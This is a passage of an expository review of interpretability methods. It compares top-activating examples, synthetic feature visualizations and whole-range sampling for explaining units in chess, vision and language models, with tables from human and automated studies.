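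2. **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild *v* from patterns of internal activity in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games always reproduced better, which removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both steps. Schut and colleagues call the positions they used for teaching "prototypes". Each prototype is a single position, not an average, and any position that satisfies the inequalities qualifies, even if it isn't one of the strongest cases.

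In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the two plans have in common.

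The four players were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last test and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

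| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For the concept with the bishop and queen moves, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

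The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts it less than three above zero. A simpler check is to count only whether scores rose or fell. If both were equally likely, then about 5% of the time scores would rise on at least eight of the ten concepts where they changed. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

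It's also unclear what the players learned. The second set of puzzles could have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely because players this strong routinely look for such moves. But a player who got no puzzles right at first, and then saw 12 solutions that broke the usual principles, might well try stranger moves next time.

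A control group could separate these explanations. When the learner was a program, Schut and colleagues also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves, as a control, and it improved much less than it did with the selected positions. The four players' results show that experts can learn something useful from a dozen or so real examples of concepts that nobody can name. But no grandmasters studied random positions, so the experiment can't show how much the players' learning depended on which positions they studied.

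## Real images and synthetic images as explanations of vision units

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters with only one kind of example. Researchers who study image networks have compared two kinds, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and synthetic images. Their main experiments with people date from 2020 and 2021 and used synthetic images made with a 2017 method. Newer methods produce much clearer pictures, but researchers have mostly tested those pictures to answer different questions.

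### How a program makes a synthetic image

The program starts with random noise and feeds it to the network. It then calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, a list of how fast the activation would change as each pixel value rises. Next, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

new *x* = *x* + *η* × ∇*a*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the activation, ∇*a*(*x*) is the gradient and *η* is the step size. If the gradient is 2 for one pixel and −1 for another, and *η* is 0.01, the program raises the first pixel by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01. It repeats this many times, computing a new gradient each time.

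Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that these steps alone produce an image full of noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Researchers therefore usually have the program maximize the activation minus a penalty. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), with *a* for the activation, the program looks for the image with the highest

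*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*),

where *R*(*x*) is the penalty and *λ* sets how much it counts.

Olah and colleagues describe several kinds of constraint. The program can penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which reduces noise but also weakens real edges. It can shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. It can also use a second model trained on real images, which gives the most photographic pictures, but people may not be able to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second model. A later method called MACO treats the image as a sum of waves and changes only the position of each wave, keeping its strength fixed.

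The constraint can affect the picture as much as the unit does. Suppose a unit responds to stripes of strength *s* and to a fine checkerboard of strength *c*, and its activation is 2*s* + 3*c*. With a penalty of *s*² + *c*², the best image has *s* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, so the checkerboard dominates. With a harsher penalty on fine patterns, say *s*² + 5*c*², the best image for the same unit has *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, so it shows mostly stripes. This second image is a better explanation if photographs never contain such checkerboards, but it is misleading if they do.

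### The case for synthetic images

Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces. The photographs that most activate a unit that responds only to eyes would therefore be full of faces, and a person might conclude that the unit responds to dogs. When a program builds an image from noise to activate the unit, nothing pushes the program to add a muzzle unless the muzzle raises the activation.

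Synthetic images can also show things that a collection of photographs lacks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) argues for using them because neurons often respond to concepts that natural images don't fully represent.

An example from Olah and colleagues shows that a single synthetic image can mislead people about what a unit responds to. The image for one unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, but all of them had a fur-like texture. Real examples broadly confirmed that the unit responded to this texture, and they included a spoon with a similar texture and color.

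The extra term can introduce unrelated details. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that real examples have a big advantage here, because a dataset already contains varied inputs at every level of activation.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski and colleagues compared these synthetic images with photographs, which they intended only as a simple baseline. In their first experiment, ten participants, all familiar with image networks, made predictions about 45 channels. For each channel, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, either all real or all synthetic.

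Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real images and 82% of the time with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, these scores correspond to knowing it for 84% of the pairs with real images and 64% with synthetic ones. On correct trials, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real images and were highly confident much more often.

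The second experiment, with ten experts and 13 lay people, covered 80 channels and varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 73% | 64% |

Participants scored higher with real images than with synthetic ones in every display, including two others that showed either nine strong images alone or one strong and one weak image. Scores tended to rise when participants saw more images or saw weak images as well as strong ones, and they rose more for real images. Some participants said the weak images were crucial for ruling out the test photograph that resembled them.

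Experts and lay people did about equally well, and both did better with real images. Real images also worked better for channels that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret. But they didn't work better for every channel. For one channel in the first experiment, nine of the ten participants were right with real images and only four with synthetic ones. For another channel, those numbers were reversed.

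The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the real ones. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the program early to match the activations of real images, the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. With this method, images were therefore legible only when they activated the channels far more strongly than photographs do.

### Whether the test favored real images

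The test images were real photographs from the same extremes of activation as the real reference images. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing the test image more similar to the reference images that strongly activate the channel. People can do that without knowing what the channel responds to. If nine strongly activating photographs all show dogs, and the test pair is another dog and a mountain, a person will choose the dog whether the channel responds to dogs, fur or eyes. A synthetic image of fur would be harder to match with the dog, even if it showed more exactly what the channel responds to.

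Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of synthetic images had argued that these images capture what a unit detects more precisely because they don't have to be realistic. The reply is a good one for anyone who wants to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't show that people who saw the real images understood what caused the responses. The researchers also accept that the results might differ for less extreme test photographs.

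The weak reference images also make the scores harder to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control on two of the nine networks in a later study that used this test. They replaced the strong images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently by using the weak images to eliminate the wrong answer.

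In Borowski's experiments, elimination may have been easier with weak photographs than with weak synthetic images. That could explain part of the gap between 91% and 72%, but not the gap between 73% and 64%, because participants in that condition saw no weak images.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square, 90 pixels wide, over a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy that activated the unit more. Matching whole pictures doesn't help in this test, but if synthetic images show what causes a response, people who have seen them should know which part of the photograph matters.

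The researchers recruited 323 people online and analyzed five groups of 50, with 18 main trials each. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine top photographs
- five top photographs and four synthetic images
- top photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no reference images

The group with synthetic images chose correctly 67% of the time. The other three groups with references scored between 66% and 67%. The group without references scored 60% and was the only one that differed significantly from the others. The study's two first authors also took the test as experts and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

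People could beat chance without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy with the main object least covered would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less variation, such as a patch of blue sky. People who saw reference images of any kind scored about 4 points higher than these rules.

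Real images no longer outperformed synthetic ones in this test, which supports the suspicion that they had benefited from resembling the test photographs. Synthetic images didn't do better than real ones either, though their advocates would have expected them to. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 points for each group, so synthetic images could still have a modest advantage that the experiment missed. The squares were also too coarse to test some of the distinctions that synthetic images are supposed to make clear, such as whether a unit responds to eyes or to faces. A square that covers a dog's eye may also cover much of its face, and then a person who thinks the unit responds to faces will give the same answer as one who knows it responds to eyes.

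### Different paths through the network

*Don't trust your eyes* tests the images on the network itself. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as photographs of cats do.

The researchers used units in the final layer of Inception V1, each of which stands for a known category. At each layer, they used rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activated the units. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own category. In those layers, photographs of cats were about as dissimilar to the synthetic cat as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

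We should expect some difference between synthetic images and photographs. Photographs of airplanes share a blue sky, and an image that isolates the cause should leave the sky out. But it should still have wings, and the middle layers of this network include units that respond to parts of objects. The result is therefore strong evidence that these synthetic images reach a high activation by a different route from photographs. It applies most directly to the final layer, since the route to a unit in an early layer is much shorter.

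The paper recommends synthetic images for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does. It also shows that someone with access to a model can make its synthetic images show almost anything while barely changing how the model responds to real images.

### What the strongest and weakest images can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* also proves that better synthesis can't remove all the uncertainty. Even someone who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations, may be uncertain how strongly a new image will activate it.

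Someone who has seen a unit's strongest and weakest images and knows their activations can always guess halfway between the two activations for a new image, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error if all they know besides this is that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, there is another that has the same strongest and weakest images and the same two activations, but responds so differently to other images that no single set of predictions works for both. A second theorem extends this result to the easier question of whether the new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

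Two simple units that each look at two pixels show the problem. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Pixels | Unit A: 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ | Unit B: 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units activate most strongly on the image with both pixels at 1 and least strongly on the image with both at 0. These two images don't show that one unit responds mostly to the first pixel and the other mostly to the second.

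The input that most activates a linear unit looks like the unit's weights only when the norm of the whole image is fixed. Here each pixel has its own limit, so the program pushes every pixel to that limit, however small its weight.

The guarantee does hold for some very simple units, such as a linear unit with a single input. If a person knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, they can also tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

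The theorems concern guarantees, so synthetic images can still be useful for many real units, as the 82% score suggests. The theorems also don't show that photographs are better. Nine top photographs give the activation at only nine points, and a sufficiently irregular unit could have any activation between them. The theorems are a reason not to judge a unit by its extremes alone, whether real or synthetic.

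### Newer synthetic images

The pictures in these experiments now look dated. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates images whose activations inside the network resemble those of real images, instead of images that maximize a unit's activation. For an internal unit, the method collects 50 patches of photographs that activate it strongly and records how many weak and strong activations they produce in each channel of the earlier layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. This avoids endlessly repeated patterns, which would produce too many strong activations. The method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, to keep out irrelevant content such as the grass behind a bird.

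The first test used images of whole categories. A network called ResNet-50 assigned 29% of the images made with MACO to the intended category, compared with 99.9% of those made with VITAL. CLIP, a model that was not used to make the images, recognized 13% of the MACO images, 67% of the VITAL images and 69% of real photographs.

The results for 90 internal neurons of ResNet-50 are more surprising, because synthetic images are supposed to activate a neuron more than any photograph does. The scores for MACO imply that its images produced a higher activation than a top photograph only about 26% of the time. VITAL's did so about 56% of the time.

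In a study with 58 people, VITAL also did better than older methods. Participants rated how well category images fitted a word and how well images of internal neurons fitted patches that activated them, and they described category images in their own words. These tasks measure whether a picture is recognizable and resembles the real patches, but not whether people learn more from it than from those patches. Because VITAL starts from the photographs that most activate a unit, it may reproduce whatever those photographs happen to share, which weakens the original argument that synthetic images reveal causes independently of the data.

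Other new methods use image generators to make pictures realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the generator Stable Diffusion produces an image that strongly activates the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can't carry all the information about what a feature responds to. Their method guides the generator with the feature's activation directly. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image among natural images, the method aims to draw images with probability

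*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(*β* × *a*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* = 0 the result is a random natural image, and a higher *β* favors stronger activations.

Suppose 90% of images don't activate a feature, 9% activate it at 2 and 1% activate it at 5. With *β* = 0.5, these shares become 71%, 19% and 10%. With *β* = 1, the images that activate it at 5 make up 49%, and the other two groups make up the rest. The method can therefore construct images that aren't all extreme.

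Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, the images this formula produces stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. They treat that closeness as a measure of how easily people can interpret the images. This is plausible because strange pictures are hard to read, but a realistic picture of a dog can leave a person just as unsure whether the feature responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole animal.

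Realism may also matter less for some uses. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimization to the internal features of image generators and reports that the method reveals structure dataset examples don't.

In the newest human experiment, Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic image of each feature made with MACO, along with nine top photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people, on features that SAEs had found in six networks.

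In the clicking test, participants have no second photograph to rule out, and they can pick out an eye more precisely with a click than with a large square. On a scale where 50 is chance, median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks. But everyone saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, a mixture of the two kinds had worked no better than either alone.

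Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. When describing features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, which scored lowest of the six networks in the clicking test.

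## Strongest examples or examples from the whole range

Borowski and colleagues used test photographs that activate a channel more extremely than most of the images a network processes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the prediction test on a much larger scale and then used test photographs with less extreme activations.

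### Slightly less extreme test photographs

The researchers tested 767 units from nine image networks, the smallest being Inception V1. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for inattentive participants. With nine strong and nine weak photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between the networks. Bigger networks and bigger training sets didn't make units easier to understand. Synthetic references worked worse than photographs on all seven networks where both were tried.

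For each unit, the researchers reserved the 180 strongest photographs as possible references and took the strong test images from the next 20. They chose the weak images in the same way. The dataset holds about a million photographs, so participants saw only photographs from the top and bottom 0.02%.

The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with strong test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, and weak ones from the matching points at the other end. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Even at that point, about 10,000 photographs in a million activate the unit more strongly than the test image. The units that people predicted well in the easy test were not reliably the ones they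 predicted well in the harder tests.

Part of the fall may be due to harder comparisons rather than poorer understanding. The two test images had closer activations in the harder tests, and someone who knows that a unit responds to fur can still find it hard to judge which of two pictures has more fur.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder tests were unfair. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate peak in its distribution of activations, they might reflect a different behavior from the rest, and nobody could learn about one behavior from examples of the other. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they concluded that the harder test images probably reflect the same behavior as the references.

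The check is weaker than it looks, because the 15 units came from Inception V1, while the harder tests used two other networks. A single peak can also come from two concepts. Suppose a unit responds equally often to dogs and cats, and its activations follow a bell curve for each, with averages of 2 for dogs and 3.5 for cats and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The two curves merge into one smooth peak, yet 97% of the images with an activation of 5 show cats, and 93% of those with an activation of 1 show dogs. Someone who saw only the top nine photographs would learn about the cats and then do badly on ordinary images.

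### One neuron in three collections of text

Top examples also depend on which collection of inputs the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at which ones activated each neuron most.

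The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on exact dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each collection suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

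To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the strongest sentences for a neuron, the strongest for a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. A random direction combines all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything.

| Ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
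|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random | 4 of 29 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns for each neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same neighborhood and have something in common. The collections also occupy different regions, so the subject of the farthest neighborhood differs between collections.

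Suppose texts are points on a two-dimensional map. One collection has recipes at (3, 0) and football reports at (0, 3), and another has contracts at (2, −1) and poems at (−1, 2). A text's activation is how far it lies along a chosen direction. Along the horizontal axis, recipes score 3 and football reports 0, while contracts score 2 and poems −1, so the direction looks like a recipe detector in the first collection and a contract detector in the second. Turning the direction by 30 degrees doesn't change which texts score highest. Half of all possible directions pick out recipes and contracts, and the other half pick out football reports and poems. Every direction therefore seems to have a clear meaning in each collection, even one the model never uses.

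Examples from the whole range give a better test of whether a direction stands for a concept, because words related to the concept should become steadily more or less common along that direction. The researchers found such a trend in 27% of the neuron-word pairs they checked in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. In about 6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose in both collections or fell in both, roughly twice as many as we would expect if the two collections were unrelated. So some neurons have trends that hold across collections, but most of the trends in one collection didn't appear in the other.

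Researchers still judge features by their strongest examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a language model ten strong examples of an SAE feature and passes the feature if one meaningful concept fits at least six of them and no rule about surface wording would suffice. In BERT, the patterns annotators found in random directions covered an average of 6.9 out of ten sentences. SAE features may be more meaningful than those directions, but a threshold of six can't show this without a comparison with random directions.

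### Explaining a feature and scoring the explanation

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 would cost about $25,000. In the automated alternative, one language model explains a feature and another tests the explanation, and researchers have to choose examples for both steps.

When OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, it used the strongest examples for the first step. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI found that these led to better explanations than random text did and used the top 20 passages for each neuron. The second model then predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

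Random passages alone are a poor test, because most neurons rarely respond and nearly every correct prediction would be zero. OpenAI therefore scored explanations on a mix of random passages and those that activated the neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe this mix as the standard choice in later work, and point out that it saves money but introduces bias.

Mixing top passages with random ones leaves out the middle of the range. The invented "apology" feature activates on one passage in 1,000, so there is a 99.5% chance that it activates on none of five random passages. A test with five top passages and five random ones would therefore nearly always contain only effusive apologies and unrelated text. The explanation "effusive apologies" would score almost perfectly, even though 90% of the passages that activate the feature have an activation below 2 and few of those are effusive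 apologies.

OpenAI was fairly open about this limit. It said it had found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, and that these account for most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the explanations more literally, as claims that a neuron responds to all texts about a concept and to no others, and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

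Judging an explanation only by the strongest inputs can also reward labels that are too broad. In one test, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes as perhaps the most common, people see a neuron's strongest inputs and say whether a label fits them. This measures only recall, the share of those inputs that the label covers. The label "text" would get a perfect score for any neuron in a language model. Random passages that don't activate the neuron catch an error this crude, but EleutherAI, a research group, warns that they are a weak test of precision. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain "stop", so they will rarely reveal the error.

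### Three ways to choose the examples

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples for the model that writes the explanations. For each of more than 500 SAE features, the model read 40 passages, which were either the ones that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all those that activated it, or equal numbers from different parts of the ranking by activation strength. They tested all three methods the same way, using 100 passages that activated the feature (ten from each tenth of the ranking) and 100 that didn't.

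They scored each explanation in three ways. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether marked words fit the explanation. The embedding score uses a smaller model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage, and checks whether the activating passages come out as more similar. Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three. The table shows the median across features:

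| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From different parts of the ranking | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (an explanation of some other feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Examples from the whole range did better on fuzzing and detection, while the strongest examples did better on embedding. The strongest examples may do better on embedding because a short, specific phrase resembles the right passages more closely than a long description with several alternatives. All the differences are small compared with those between features. With the strongest examples, the middle half of the features scored between 0.64 and 0.83 on fuzzing. Showing the model 40 examples instead of 10 improved fuzzing and detection about as much as switching from the strongest examples to random ones.

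The scores also suggest that trained SAE features are less prone to the illusion seen in BERT. Explanations for an SAE with random, untrained directions scored only 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. People may find a pattern in the top examples of a random direction, but that pattern does little to help them predict new cases.

Explanations that people wrote for 100 features scored about as well as the language model's. Paulo and colleagues report no comparison of sampling methods for the human-written explanations, so the advantage of examples from the whole range may not hold for human readers.

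### Whether the wide test favors wide samples

The tests covered the whole range of activations, which should favor explanations written from examples across that range. Paulo and colleagues say the advantage would disappear if the tests used only the passages with the strongest activations.

Suppose one explanation of the "apology" feature is "effusive apologies", and it fits the strongest tenth of the activating passages and nothing else. Another is "polite phrases that soften bad news", and it fits 90% of the activating passages from every part of the range, but also 5% of the silent ones. The kind of test decides which explanation wins:

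| Test | "Effusive apologies" | "Polite phrases that soften bad news" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passages from the whole range, 100 silent | 55% | 92.5% |
| 100 of the strongest passages, 100 silent | 100% | 92.5% |

The wide test is arguably fairer. It takes equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the ranking, so strong and weak activations appear in the same proportions that someone would encounter when using the label to predict when the feature will respond.

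But half of the test passages are silent, compared with 99.9% of passages in the text. In a million passages, the broader explanation would match 900 of the 1,000 that activate the feature and 49,950 that don't, so about 98% of its matches would be wrong. The narrower explanation would match only 100 passages, all of which activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this difference. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting silent passages, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker. Which explanation is better depends on whether missed cases or false alarms matter more, and false alarms look rarer in a test where half the passages are silent than they would be in use.

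### The effect of the text and the random draw

A gap of a few points also matters less if the scores themselves are unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found that the random draw of examples can affect a score far more than the design of the SAE does, also varied the collection of text, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. The shares of the variation for two of their scores on two language models were:

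| Score and model | Collection of text | Random draw | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, Pythia-160M | 38% | 50% | 2% |
| Correlation, Apertus-8B | 39% | 47% | 3% |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 46% | 17% | 15% |

The correlation here is the type of score that OpenAI introduced. The paper reports some of these shares inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives 59% instead of 50% for the random draw on Pythia-160M, but the sources rank in the same order.

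Each of five random draws took ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most, so the draws didn't compare strong examples with weak ones. For common features, all of these passages are strong examples. But only 143 of 258 features on Pythia-160M had at least ten activating passages in the main collection, so for the rarer features a pool of 100 would include even the weakest examples.

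On Pythia-160M, the correlation averaged 0.71 with the ten strongest passages, while the averages for the five random draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Most of this instability doesn't seem to come from the explanations. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, a difference that van der Ben and colleagues attribute to the passages in the test. A researcher who saw only the lowest score might discard a good explanation.

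Average detection scores were much steadier, ranging from 0.61 to 0.63 across the five draws. That spread is about as large as the detection gap between the strongest and wider samples in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Their fuzzing gap of 0.03 to 0.04 is larger than the 0.01 spread in fuzzing scores between draws. This suggests that the advantage of wider samples is real for fuzzing but could be due to chance for detection, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and scored fuzzing and detection differently.

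The choice of text collection matters here, as it did for BERT. The ten features with the best explanations, ranked by correlation score, in one collection of mostly web text overlapped no more than chance with the ten best in another. Some features responding only to certain subjects could explain this, but that is less likely when the two collections are so similar.

### Features whose meaning changes with strength

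Choosing between the strongest examples and examples from the whole range would matter less if a feature meant the same thing at every strength. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using an odd-one-out task that needs no label. The judge sees five short passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's ranking. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

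The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenths. For the features easiest to interpret, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenths, so weak activations aren't always noise.

They then used five passages that all activated the feature, four from one tenth by activation strength and one from another. If the feature has the same meaning throughout, a judge should do no better than guessing. A language model found the odd one out 51% of the time when one passage from the weakest tenth was mixed with four from the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when one strong passage was mixed with four weak ones.

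If strength measured the degree of a single quality, finding one weak passage among four strong ones should have been about as hard as finding one strong passage among four weak ones. The weak passage was probably easier to find because strong passages resemble one another, while weak ones vary. If so, people who see only strong examples will find it easy to name a theme, and people who see only weak ones may find several themes or none.

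Research on individual neurons supports the same conclusion. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report that the inputs that activate a neuron less strongly are often very different from those that activate it most, and that people can't reliably predict them from the strongest examples alone. They also found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's effect on the network. Each strong activation may have a large effect, but there are few of them. If the "apology" feature's 900 weak activations average 1, the next 80 average 5 and the top 20 average 9, the top 20 contribute only 12% of the total activation.

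Researchers disagree about how neatly concepts divide a neuron's range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that each concept's activations form roughly a bell curve, and that in most neurons that respond to several concepts, the curves have different averages and limited overlap. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes the groups of related words that activate a neuron as spread across its range rather than confined to separate bands, though the higher bands are more uniform. Both descriptions fit the invented unit that responds to cats and dogs. At an activation of 2.75, half of its images show cats and half show dogs, but near the top of its range almost all show cats. A uniform set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has only one meaning.

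### Sharp explanations and complete ones

Two features from Paulo and colleagues show what each kind of sample can miss. When the language model saw only the strongest examples of the first feature, it concluded that the feature responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it saw examples from the whole range, its explanation also included zones, cushions, the slang word "buff" and the television character Buffy. This explanation was clumsier but far more accurate, scoring 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the other. The feature responds partly to spelling, which was apparent only from the wider sample.

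For the second feature, the model used the wide sample to write a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. When the model was given the strongest examples instead, its explanation was that the feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and this scored 0.89 on both tests. The tests covered the whole range, so the food explanation must have fitted many of the weaker activations too. The feature's meaning was fairly consistent, but the model didn't identify it from the wide sample. A person might miss it too, since weak examples contain many details unrelated to the feature.

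The field has partly moved toward wide samples. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 examples from across the range for each feature in order to capture all of its behavior. But a single phrase still has to cover effusive apologies and notices about cancelled trains, or leave one of them out. Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead. For the "apology" feature, this might be

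activation ≈ 8 × (effusive apology) + 1 × (polite notice of bad news),

where each bracket is 1 if the passage fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. This explanation predicts that the feature will respond to both kinds of passage, and much more strongly to the first.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared weighted sums of concepts with explanations from four other leading methods, using human raters and neurons in image networks. To save money, the researchers used importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often than a random sample would, then gives those images less weight in the average. If strong images appear 100 times as often as in a random sample, each counts for a hundredth as much. The score then represents the whole range without having raters view thousands of uninformative images. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000, and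 the weighted sums scored highest by a clear margin.

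## Borderline examples and examples where the feature is silent

A feature responds to all of its strong, weak and random examples. These can show that a label is too narrow, as the notice about the cancelled train does for "effusive apologies", but not that it is too broad, because any broader concept that contains the right one also fits them.

### Ruling out wider concepts

The strongest examples of the invented "apology" feature also fit "regret" and "polite text". To rule out either label, a person needs a passage that fits it but doesn't activate the feature:

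| Passage on which the feature is silent | Label it rules out |
|---|---|
| "I wish I had never sold that house." | Regret |
| "Thank you for the lovely flowers." | Polite text |
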